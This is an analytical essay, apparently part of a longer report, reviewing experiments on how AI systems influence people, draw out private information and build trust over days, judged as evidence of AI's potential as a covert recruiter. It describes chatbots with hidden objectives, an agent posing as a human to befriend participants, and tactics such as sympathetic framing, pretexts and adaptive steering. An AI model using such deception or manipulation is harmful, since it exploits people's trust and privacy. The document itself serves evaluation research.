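A model may have more influence when it does not look like a persuader. Many people now work for hours with a coding agent that writes, calculates and gives advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. The study behind that post, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in causal inference (working out from data what causes what). Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyze whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory program.

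The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, such as whether to weight all farms equally or give larger farms more weight. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, but was instructed to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

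Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had already taken the other side, they switched in 60% of cases. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance (p = .069). But the options the agent favored in the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

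That last analysis was exploratory, but it is the most relevant to recruitment. No single choice about weighting farms commits anyone to closing a program, yet the four choices together largely settled whether to close it. Similarly, none of the engineer's early steps looked like a decision to hand over a document. The analysts, however, had no reason to resist, because both options were respectable, the cooperative did not exist, and following the agent did them no harm. Judging from KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), many had no view to defend. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

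Afterward, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. That doesn't show that the rest failed to notice its influence, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying where the reasons came from. Stronger evidence is that just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

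An evaluator could adapt the questionnaire from the Scharff experiments, asking people to mark which of their arguments came from the agent and checking their answers against the transcript. That would measure whether people knew about the influence even if they didn't mention it unprompted.

People may be just as unaware when the advice is bad. In a randomized experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in September, 233 participants consulted AI advisers about ordinary purchases and personal problems. Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly 5 to 8. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called the adviser with only a hidden objective helpful, compared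 with 78.9% for the one that also had a set of influence tactics and 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Asking people whether a conversation helped them is therefore a poor way to detect manipulation.

### What one conversation leaves out

All of these researchers set out to study influence within one conversation, so it isn't a fault that they didn't measure recruitment. But if someone uses their results to judge how dangerous a model would be as a recruiter, some of the omissions will make the danger look greater than it is, and others will make it look smaller.

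| What the tests leave out | What happens in the tests | How the risk looks as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Researchers take whoever signs up and assign them at random | Too small for an operator who can pick the most receptive people, too large for one who needs a particular, wary person |
| Keeping the person talking | Participants earn money for taking part | Too large |
| Memory | The whole conversation fits in the model's input | Too large if the model forgets or contradicts itself later, too small if it could make use of what it learned earlier |
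| Trust built before the request | The persuader is a stranger throughout | Probably too small |
| Rising requests | Participants get a few small requests at most, all at the end of a single session | Too small for how far someone might eventually go, too large if a tester treats a £1 gift as a stand-in for a serious breach |
| Disclosure as an outcome | Researchers score opinions, choices and gifts | Too small, because anything the model learns counts for nothing |
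| Secrecy | Participants decide alone, with no chance to ask anyone | Too large where a colleague would have stepped in, too small where the operator can persuade the target to tell nobody |
| Delayed effects | Researchers usually measure within minutes | Too large for beliefs, which fade, and about right for a single act that nobody can undo |

Paying participants probably affects the size of the estimate most. Suppose a model can get 30% of paid participants to do something. If only one stranger in 20 answered its first message, and half of those stayed long enough to hear the request, it would succeed with 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.75%, of the people it contacted. A trial with paid participants measures only the 30%. A scammer who messaged 10,000 people would still find about 75 victims, but a spy who needed the one engineer with access to a test report would almost certainly fail.

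Randomized trials have a similar problem because they measure an average effect. An approach that works very well on one person in a hundred and not at all on the other 99 would barely change the average. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people by things like age and politics and found the AI ahead in nearly every group, with a larger lead among people who knew less about the issue. But case officers look for a debt, a grudge or a recent divorce, and researchers would have to record such things beforehand to learn whether a model exploits them. They would also need a very good reason to run such a trial, since people in these situations are the most likely to be hurt by it.

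There is less evidence on trust than the manuals suggest. In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, a caller whose earlier call was just to introduce himself did only slightly better than one who had never called before. Most practitioners think a friendship of several weeks has a much stronger effect, and they may be right, but a single-conversation test can't measure it. Researchers have begun running trials in which people talk to a model over several days.

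Akbulut and colleagues prevented participants in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window, so that they couldn't discover that the charities were invented. This was sensible for the experiment, but it also removed the most obvious defense against a con artist, which is to look him up. An engineer with six weeks to think has many chances to search for the newsletter or mention it at lunch. It's uncertain how much this would protect him, since Jinchao Wei's friend told him to delete the contact and Wei carried on. Evaluators can test this by letting some participants consult another person before they decide.

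Changes in opinion fade, but this is only partly reassuring. Fading matters a good deal in politics, where a vote may come months after the conversation. In espionage or fraud, the target has to be convinced only until he has sent the document or the money. An operator who wants a second document needs the effect to last or has to renew it. None of these experiments repeated the conversation to see whether the effect would build up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future work.

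Of the things these tests miss, personal disclosure would be the easiest to measure, because the conversations already exist. Someone arguing about immigration or savings may mention her employer, income or health, but this doesn't affect her score. Participants evidently disclosed such details often in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't let the researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because they often contain personal data, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants volunteered this information to a stranger whose instructions were to change their opinions or raise money, not to seek personal details.

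## Experiments in which AI systems draw out private information

Some researchers have measured disclosure as their outcome. Their systems learn about people in two ways, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. A person may state a fact, as the engineer did when he grumbled that one component kept failing, or the operator may infer it from other remarks. Suppose the engineer never mentions a component, but complains in the second week about long days in the cold chamber and in the third about a supplier in Osaka who has stopped answering email. A stranger who knows the industry might guess which part is late. The engineer can decide not to state a fact, but he can't easily tell what his other remarks imply.

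Stated facts and inferences also need different scoring. Anyone can count the stated facts in a transcript, but inferences don't appear there, so scoring them requires the operator to commit to a guess and the evaluator to know the right answer.

### Asking strangers about themselves

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 people recruited online. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three freely downloadable models and four sets of instructions. Participants thought they were giving feedback on a chatbot. They learned the real purpose afterward and could then withdraw their data.

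The first chatbot had no special instructions. The second was direct and openly asked for personal details throughout. The third helped with whatever the person wanted and then asked for personal details. The fourth did the same but was also sympathetic. It validated people's feelings, told short stories about others in a similar position and promised confidentiality. A program counted the personal details that each participant disclosed, in 103 categories, and its results largely matched a human coder's on a sample of 60 conversations.

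| Chatbot | Details disclosed | Participants' ratings | Confirmed cases of false details (40 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Close to none | Low risk | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with the next | Risky, asks too much | 16 |
| Helps, then asks | Most, level with the last | Risky, asks too much | 17 |
| Sympathetic | Fewer than those two, far more than the ordinary one | As trustworthy as the ordinary one | 4 |

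King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that malicious chatbots obtained up to 12.5 times more personal information than an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for any, so the ratio mostly shows that people answer questions. A comparison with a form is more informative. When the researchers asked people to fill in their details in exchange for a more personalized chat, 24% disclosed some, compared with over 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot.

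The university also calls the sympathetic chatbot the most effective, which is true only on some measures. Direct asking produced more details, but also more lies. The researchers checked some participants' answers against their records on the recruitment site. Of the 41 people checked who admitted giving false details, 40 had done so. Of the 20 who said they had been truthful, 17 had been.

In a hypothetical case, a direct chatbot gets ten details, of which 60% are true, and a sympathetic one gets seven, of which 90% are true. The sympathetic chatbot gets fewer details but slightly more true ones, 6.3 versus 6. The trial doesn't show which of the real chatbots obtained more true information, because the records covered only basic facts such as age and country. But it does show that a raw count of disclosures is a poor score, and that the ranking of two approaches might depend on whether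 the disclosures are checked for accuracy.

This result seems to contradict the Scharff experiments, in which the indirect approach usually obtained more information than direct questions. The reason may be that the chatbot participants had less to protect. People playing informants in the Scharff experiments were told to limit what they revealed, whereas participants most often told these chatbots their age, hobbies and country. Few people keep their hobbies secret, and anyone who doesn't want to share them can invent one. Direct questions might work much less well for obtaining something like a confidential test report.

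Participants expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The figure was 19% for the chatbot that helped first. Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic chatbot, although a few people found its stories inauthentic and one asked why an AI needed to know. The malicious chatbots asked for personal data in a similar share of conversations, so Zhan and colleagues attributed the difference in discomfort to the manner and relevance of the questions.

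The chatbots' behavior didn't always match their instructions. In 54% of its conversations, the direct chatbot helped people before asking for information, although it hadn't been told to, which may be why it did no better or worse than the one instructed to help. The smallest model, from Mistral, asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then drifted into answering questions, so it would be unlikely to carry out a six-week plan. The largest, a version of Llama 3, obtained the most information, but it tended to ask several questions at once, which people complained about. Evaluators comparing strategies need to check that each model carried out the one it was given.

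### Going after one kind of information

A case officer wants specific information, and someone's hobbies are useful only as a way to get it. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) therefore told some of their chatbots to obtain a particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details, while helping with an ordinary task. (Zhang's team, in Beijing, is separate from Zhan's, in London.) The 84 participants were Chinese adults, mostly university students. Each had nine conversations about study, work or daily life, and each conversation started afresh.

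Even the weakest chatbot in the experiment had the hidden aim and instructions to phrase things unobtrusively. Others also used one of four tactics, including gradually changing the subject and outright deception, or picked among the four at random. An adaptive version estimated how willing and able the person was to answer, then chose a tactic accordingly.

The adaptive version had the highest success rate, obtaining the targeted kind of information in 73.3% of conversations. The deceptive tactic alone succeeded in 63.3%, and the others had lower rates. The paper's headline result is that tactics raised the success rate by 205%, but this depends on the baseline rate, which the paper gives as 20.2% in one place and 32.7% in another. The six versions with tactics averaged about 57%, which is 75% higher than 32.7%.

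The figures for the tactic based on social influence also don't fit together. It has a success rate of 53.5%, but an average of only 0.31 items of the targeted kind. If both figures are per conversation, that is impossible, because an average of 0.31 means that at most 31% of conversations contained such an item. The groups were also tiny, with only six people in each if the 84 participants were spread evenly over seven versions and two kinds of aim. The study is decent evidence that a chatbot can steer toward a chosen subject, but weak evidence about how much any one tactic adds.

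The comparison between targeted and untargeted chatbots is more convincing because the difference is large. Untargeted chatbots learned about people's habits in 89% of conversations but never obtained identifying credentials such as ID numbers. Chatbots that targeted credentials obtained some in 43.7% of conversations. The total number of details disclosed would not have shown this difference. Chatbots using social influence drew out the most details overall, 3.7 per conversation, but the fewest of the kind they targeted.

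In one failed attempt, a chatbot asked a participant for a work password and gave a plausible reason. The participant refused because company policy forbade sharing it, and the chatbot went back to helping. The participant could refuse without recognizing the reason as a pretext, having decided beforehand what not to tell anyone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants failed to detect the manipulation, because people rated the adaptive version about as highly as the baseline for trust and satisfaction, and more highly in the untargeted setting. But people can be satisfied with a chatbot and still notice that it is drawing out information. One participant noticed the questions but thought the chatbot was asking them so that it could help people better. On the strict definition of elicitation, in which the target never notices that anyone is seeking information, much of what happened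 in both trials was instead interviewing under a false pretext. A useful questionnaire would ask separately whether participants noticed the chatbot seeking information about them and what they thought the information was for.

This study also can't show whether the tactics work better than asking directly, because no group got a chatbot that simply asked. To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers didn't check whether the disclosures were true. Participants said afterward that they had used genuine information, but their assurance is less convincing because many people in the London trial lied to pushy chatbots.

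### Questioning real people on underground forums

DarkBot is a system that asks questions on underground forums, where people discuss hacking and fraud, to gather threat intelligence, meaning information that helps defenders prepare for attacks. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, tested it first on archived discussions and then on live ones. Its outcome measure is the most useful thing in the study for anyone designing other tests:

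added information = facts in people's messages at the end − facts in the thread before the system joined

The minus sign removes from the first list everything that is also on the second. Suppose the stranger already knows from a trade magazine that the engineer's project exists. After six weeks, the engineer's messages have mentioned the project, the delay and the component. The added information is the delay and the component.

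The measure excludes the system's own messages, so a model gets no credit for facts that only it has mentioned. This is sensible on the whole, but it would undercount what an operator learns by using Scharff's method of making claims. If the stranger says, "I bet it's the pressure sensor," and the engineer replies, "Don't get me started," the stranger has confirmed his guess, but the fact appears only in his own message. Evaluators should also count confirmed guesses as added information.

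In the first test, DarkBot saw only the opening post of each of 100 archived threads. Another language model held the rest of each thread and released a reply only when DarkBot asked directly about what was in it. DarkBot recovered 72.8% of the attack techniques in the original discussions, which the researchers counted using a public catalog of hacking methods.

Of these, however, 32.3 percentage points were already in the opening posts. The questions added 40.5 points out of a possible 67.7, or about 60% of what was missing. It took 928 questions to find 159 new techniques, roughly one for every six. A simpler version, with one model following one long set of instructions, reached 51.4% in total and found about 28% of what was missing, which shows how much the program around a model can matter.

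The simulated forum user answered any question that had an answer in the archive, and it never lied, got bored or became suspicious. The 72.8% therefore measures whether DarkBot could think of the right questions, which is one part of elicitation, but not whether people would answer them.

For that, the researchers wrote 20 opening posts and published each on two forums, BlackHatWorld on the ordinary web and Dread on the dark web. DarkBot joined the discussion on one forum and left the other alone, and each forum served as the control for half of the topics. Over seven days, the threads with DarkBot gathered an average of 3.85 more items of intelligence than their controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 7.38. The controls averaged 7.7, so this is an increase of about half, but the true effect could be close to nothing or twice as large. (The totals in the paper, 223 items against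 154, work out to 3.45 per thread instead of 3.85, so there is a mistake somewhere. It makes little difference with an interval that wide.)

Other users sent nearly the same number of messages with DarkBot (90) as without it (84). If DarkBot had an effect, it mainly made people's messages more informative.

These control threads fix a weakness in the added-information measure. People on a forum keep talking whether or not a bot joins in, so some of the information they add after it arrives has nothing to do with the bot. Subtracting the information added in a matched thread removes that part. Similarly, the engineer might have complained about his component to any friendly stranger. But no one took DarkBot's place in the control threads. The experiment therefore shows that a thread yields more when someone asks good questions, but it can't show whether DarkBot asks better ones than a human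 analyst, the natural comparison for measuring uplift.

Bossi and colleagues also had DarkBot join 104 conversations that other people had started. It got at least one reply in 22 of 33 threads on BlackHatWorld and 16 of 57 on Dread. In 14 conversations on two smaller forums, it got two replies and no useful information. The reply rate therefore depended heavily on the forum. Paid trials can't supply figures like these, because paid participants don't abandon the conversation.

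Some of the replies contained valuable information. In one thread, someone discussing a data breach described the structure of the stolen data and confirmed still having access to the database. In another, a user turned out to be testing an attack technique that had been public for only a month. These conversations have no matched threads for comparison, so nobody knows how much the users would have revealed anyway.

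During the study, no forum suspended DarkBot's accounts, no moderator intervened and nobody openly accused it of being automated. This is limited evidence that it went unnoticed, since a person who suspects a bot may just not answer, and most of the threads on Dread contained no answer. Within days, several users offered to continue in private or sent contact details. In the espionage cases, a move to a private channel was one of the clearer signs that a relationship was progressing. DarkBot did not take up the offers because the researchers had ruled out private conversations for ethical reasons.

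Nobody checked whether what people told DarkBot was true, which is a serious gap because the forum was full of fraudsters. A boast about access to a database counts the same whether or not the database exists. The CIA's experience with Zhomov shows how long someone can keep supplying material to an audience that wants to believe it.

### Working out what people haven't said

A few participants in the London trial gave their chatbot vague answers, such as that they lived in "a small city" or were "between the ages of 21-25." Zhan and colleagues warn that such vagueness may protect people less than they think, because models can infer personal attributes from partial or even inaccurate information. None of their counts include what the chatbots could have inferred. The researchers tried to anonymize the conversations for publication but kept them private because, even with names and addresses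 removed, a sequence of jobs and dates might be enough to identify someone.

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) includes inference among the abilities that its experiments have demonstrated. One way to measure inference is a guessing game in which someone withholds a fact during a conversation and a person or a model then guesses it. In a made-up example, people guess correctly 52% of the time, the best of 40 standard models 56%, and a model with extra training for the task 75%.

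An accuracy figure should be judged against how often a blind guess would be right. If there are two equally likely answers, chance is 50%, so people at 52% learned almost nothing from the conversation. They would have covered 4% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, compared with 12% for the best standard model and 50% for the specially trained one. With ten equally likely answers, chance would be 10%, and 52% would be impressive.

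Whether the best model's lead over people, 56% to 52%, is meaningful depends on how many conversations each judged. If the people and each model judged 5,000 conversations, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, and the lead is clear. If the 40 models split the 5,000 conversations, each judged 125, the margin is about 9 points, and the best of the 40 could easily reach 56% by luck. The jump to 75% would be hard to attribute to luck in either case. It would also mean that testing only standard models badly underestimates what an operator could build by training an open one.

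Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the Institute's research, describes games with 16,000 people who had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. She calls AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets in these games but doesn't give the size of their lead over people. "Superhuman" could describe a lead of four points or 23, which would raise very different security concerns. The games improve on the chatbot trials by giving people a reason to withhold information.

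AI systems can also infer private information without talking to the person. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) describes an agent that compiles a dossier on someone from public sources. Agents matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them highly accurate and gave a median estimate of 30 hours for the human work each represented. One dossier revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought "well hidden."

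This makes added information harder to measure. The measure subtracts only what was already in the thread, but a fair test of a recruiter should subtract everything the operator could have found out without talking to the target. As profiling gets cheaper, operators will be able to find out more in advance, and some disclosures that seem to show conversational skill will turn out to have been available already. A profile could also make the conversation more effective. In the Scharff experiments, interviewers did better when their claims were correct, and a model with an accurate profile has less need to invent plausible claims.

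To measure how much a conversation helped a model infer private information, an evaluator can have the model guess twice, once from public information alone and once after the conversation, and compare both guesses with the truth. Any improvement in the second guess came from the conversation. The evaluator can then compare the model's guesses with what the target said to find facts the target revealed without stating them.

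### What nobody asked the participants

Psychologists who study Scharff's technique ask each source to mark what he thinks he gave away, then compare his answers with the transcript. None of these AI studies reports that comparison. The omission is unfortunate in the two chatbot trials, because both had transcripts and gave participants a questionnaire afterward. The questionnaires asked how people felt about the chatbot, which may not indicate how well they remembered what they had told it.

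People may be able to answer such a question. In the London trial, 57 of the 61 participants whose answers could be checked were right about whether they had lied. Remembering that you invented a name is easier than remembering each thing you mentioned in passing, but people were at least willing to be honest about whether they had lied.

With the targeted chatbots in Beijing, the researchers could have run an even simpler test by asking participants which of six kinds of information the chatbot was trying to collect. Random guesses would be right about 17% of the time, so a result near that would have been good evidence that the chatbot hid its aim, and much better evidence than a high satisfaction score.

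In the chatbot trials, researchers can count the secrets participants revealed but not those they withheld, because nobody knows how many secrets an online participant has. The Scharff role-plays avoid this problem by using invented secrets, but their participants expect questions. DarkBot has a great advantage over the role-plays because the forum users had no such warning. Keeping them unaware also meant that nobody could ask them what they thought they had given away, since asking would have revealed that someone had been collecting it.

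## Trials in which people talk to an AI for days or weeks

None of those systems had to keep up a private friendship. In four trials from 2025 and 2026, people talked to an AI every day or every weekday for between five days and four weeks, which is closer to what the stranger did with the engineer. In three of them, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers mainly wanted to know how the conversations affected them. The fourth trial is the most relevant to recruitment but by far the smallest. In it, the AI posed as a person, spent a week befriending participants and then asked them for something.

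### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues had interviewed people who worked in scam compounds, and modeled their trial on the weeks in which a romance-baiting scammer builds trust. They enrolled 32 people, mostly through one university, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each person was asked to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a human who worked at the university, and the other was the agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. Ten participants dropped out, leaving 22.

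The agent played either Jairam, a freelance software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a social media consultant from Delhi. In the first days the agent chatted about food, hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day it claimed to have a mild fever and sent short, subdued messages to win sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned working on a friend's productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to download and review the app. The human partners followed a similar agenda and recommended a puzzle app on the last day. Both apps were harmless, and installing one stood in for sending money to a fake investment platform.

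Participants then filled in a survey about each partner, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings of the two. This kept differences in how trusting people are from skewing the comparison. The AI scored higher on every scale, though on two of them the difference could easily be chance.

| Scale | One of the things it asks | p-value for the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Could you talk freely, knowing this partner would want to listen? | .004 |
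| Connection | Did talking to this partner help you feel less lonely? | .020 |
| Reliability | Would this partner follow through on a promised favor? | .076 |
| Online trust | Did you feel comfortable sharing personal details? | .085 |
| Average of the scales | | .007 |

The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, which is largely about being a good listener. The lead was least certain on the scale that includes comfort with sharing personal details, which matters most to someone seeking information. Participants also took the survey after they were asked to install the app, so those who had just installed it may have rated their partner generously to be consistent with that decision.

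Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI. Gressel and colleagues describe this as nearly twice as many as the humans got, but even a 70–30 split is more than twice as many. The agent usually answered within minutes and restarted conversations that had gone quiet, so its availability may explain its lead as much as its charm does. The cause might matter for designing defenses, even though a scammer would benefit either way.

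The AI also made mistakes that should have revealed that it was an AI. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, then apologized for being forgetful, and people accepted the apology. A single contradiction may therefore damage trust less than expected, at least within a week. A few participants wondered whether their partner was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

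When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since fraud victims also tend to recognize the warning signs afterward. That is plausible, but some participants may have half-suspected all along and kept chatting because they enjoyed it. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right because they didn't ask participants before the reveal to rate how likely each partner was to be a machine.

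### Ten people against four

On the last day, 46% of the 22 participants (about ten) complied with the AI's request and 18% (about four) with the human's. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the humans, so either true rate could be far from the one observed.

The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the difference is real, because the same people faced both partners. Someone who installed both apps, or neither, tells us nothing about which partner was more effective. Only those who complied with one partner and refused the other do. If the partners were equally effective, each of these people would be like a coin toss, as likely to favor the human as the AI. With n such people, of whom k favored the AI, the chance of a split at least this lopsided in either direction is

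p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six complied only with the AI and none only with the human. Six tosses all come up heads one time in 64, and doubling that gives p = .03. But the paper doesn't report how many people complied with both partners, and every other possibility gives a weaker result.

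| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | .03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | .07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | .11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | .15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | .18 |

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but it meets the usual .05 threshold only in the top row. If people's answers to the two partners were independent, about two people would have complied with both. The actual number may be higher, since some people tend to install whatever a friendly person recommends. But it could also be lower, because both requests came on the same day and some people may have been willing to install only one new app. The AI probably outperformed these particular humans, but 22 participants are too few to tell by how much.

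The two requests differed in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix. A productivity app may appeal to more people than a puzzle game. The AI's persona had also mentioned its app two days earlier and claimed to have worked on it, which made the request a personal favor. To find out which partner was more persuasive, the researchers should have had both ask for the same thing in the same way, or swapped the apps for half of the participants.

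The human partners also had only six hours of training, while Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat of violence. The trial therefore shows that an AI can do better than briefly trained staff. That is still worrying, because scam compounds also start new workers quickly, with scripts to copy.

Other features of the trial make 46% a poor guide to what an AI could achieve with strangers. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the university's reputation gave participants a reason to trust them. Participants had agreed not to discuss the study with anyone until it ended, so they couldn't ask a friend about the app. They also had to talk to each partner every day to be paid. Each of these features would tend to raise compliance with both partners.

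The paper says in one place that the ten people who dropped out left for reasons unrelated to the study, and in another that their reasons were time or interest. A recruiter has failed if the target loses interest. If we count all ten as refusals, compliance falls to 31% for the AI and 13% for the humans.

Most importantly, the trial had no control group whose partner asked them to install the app on the first day. Installing a free app is a small favor, and perhaps 46% of participants would have done it for anyone who seemed to be part of the study.

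### An AI with adjustable warmth

The UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger trial that did vary how the AI related to people. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for closeness.

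They did this with a steering vector, which changes a model's behavior from the inside. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used pairs of warm and reserved replies to find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They then added some multiple of it while the model was writing:

h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, v is the direction, and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 it jokes, expresses feelings, talks as if it had a life of its own and shows increasing interest in the person. At −1 it avoids all of that. A user can often get a model to abandon written instructions by asking it to act more like a friend, but the steered model barely changed when simulated users tried this.

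Changing λ also affects traits other than warmth. In separate tests over a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) rose from 37% to 89%. People who grew attached to the warm versions may have been responding partly to the model agreeing with them.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a 100-point scale. The warm versions began 11 points ahead of the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4. Ratings of the warm versions fell by roughly 3 points over the month as people tired of them, which accounts for about half of the change. The rest came from people coming to like the cold versions more.

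Attachment followed a different pattern. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Over the month, sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It grew by about 2 points a week with all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose both the AI and a paid daily task for good. Losing the paid task might explain some of the overall rise, but not the difference between warm and cold versions. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the AI.

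In her talk on the Institute's research, Gausen describes this pattern of wanting more and enjoying less as addiction-like, which is a strong term for changes of a few points. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with them, but it did not find that these bonds amount to true attachment or a behavioral addiction. The label hardly matters for measuring recruitment, because a target can do a favor for an AI they see as a friend without being addicted to it.

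Averages could also hide a group who responded much more strongly. Kirk and colleagues found that over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one more for every 11 when the warm version also discusses personal matters and the cold one discusses politics. But they classified people by the direction of change, so a one-point change in ratings counts the same as a forty-point change.

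The moderately warm version, at λ = 0.5, produced the most attachment, and the warmest one put some people off. A model that acts as intimate as possible would therefore be bad at recruiting people, which agrees with what case officers say about patience. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their version at λ = 0.28, so an operator might not need to make it much warmer.

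At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the choice of saying goodbye to the AI or leaving at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, so it was a more demanding measure than a rating. Among the daily users, 44% did it. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session with the AI, and the reported odds ratio of 2.02 implies that about 28% of them said goodbye:

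(0.44 / 0.56) / 2.02 ≈ 0.39, and 0.39 / 1.39 ≈ 28%

More than a quarter of people said goodbye to the AI after just one session, presumably out of politeness. The additional 16 percentage points after a month might reflect attachment, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Goodbyes also weren't clearly more common with warm versions overall, because many people said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those people, 16% felt more negative about the AI afterward, compared with 2 to 4% for the other versions.

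The results on disclosure are more useful for an evaluator. Participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at an average of 68 out of 100, far higher than any other sign of attachment. Making the model warm instead of cold added only 2.5 points. The subject of conversation mattered more. People assigned to talk about their health, careers and relationships rated their comfort 4 points higher than those assigned to politics in the first week, and 9 points higher by the fourth. If the same holds for elicitation, a recruiter gains more by choosing the right subject than by being warm. But these ratings measure comfort, not how much people revealed, and someone who is comfortable discussing a divorce with an AI may still never mention a late component.

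### Does it help to remember?

Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a model that received summaries of earlier conversations, and the other half a model that started afresh each day. Participants rated how well the AI remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the AI and little effect on most other outcomes, but it made the AI seem a bit more like a friend and less like a tool.

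In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, who also led Google's study of manipulation, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to an AI about their personal relationships. The first group's AI remembered nothing between sessions. The second group's AI received a running summary of everything the person had told it. The third group's AI began with a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's job, health, values, politics and recent life events, roughly what an operator with a dossier would have.

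People in all three groups felt closer to the AI each day, and neither memory nor the profile made a detectable difference. This suggests that a detailed profile doesn't automatically help a model befriend people, although the AI's only task in this trial was to give good advice, and participants had supplied the information themselves.

Participants may have revealed more about themselves when the AI had memory. Akbulut and colleagues counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and personal facts that participants mentioned. The count rose by about 0.16 per session without memory and 0.25 with it. By the fifth day, that difference would add up to an extra 0.4 disclosures per conversation, on an average of about three. The result is worth following up, but the evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory, the researchers didn't correct for the number of things they tested, and the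 difference between the groups' averages over the whole week just missed significance (p = .052).

Participants in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that they may have been sharing more without realizing it, which would be what researchers look for in the Scharff experiments. But the questions were about depth and intimacy, not how much participants shared, so a person who mentioned one more fact about her job could truthfully report that the conversation was no more intimate than before.

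The daily rise in disclosure within every group is also ambiguous. The list of topics begins with the qualities of a healthy relationship, and the fourth topic is a time when someone hurt you. If participants followed that order, they would have had more to reveal later in the week whether or not they felt closer to the AI. Topic order can't explain a difference between groups, because all of them had the same topics.

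After the first session, people with a personalized AI were less inclined to take its advice than those with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues wonder whether an AI that seems to know you too early feels intrusive. But the reluctance was almost as strong in the memory group, whose AI had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers note in a footnote that the two personalized versions also had different instructions from the ordinary one. That is the simpler explanation, so the result probably doesn't show that early personalization would backfire for recruiters.

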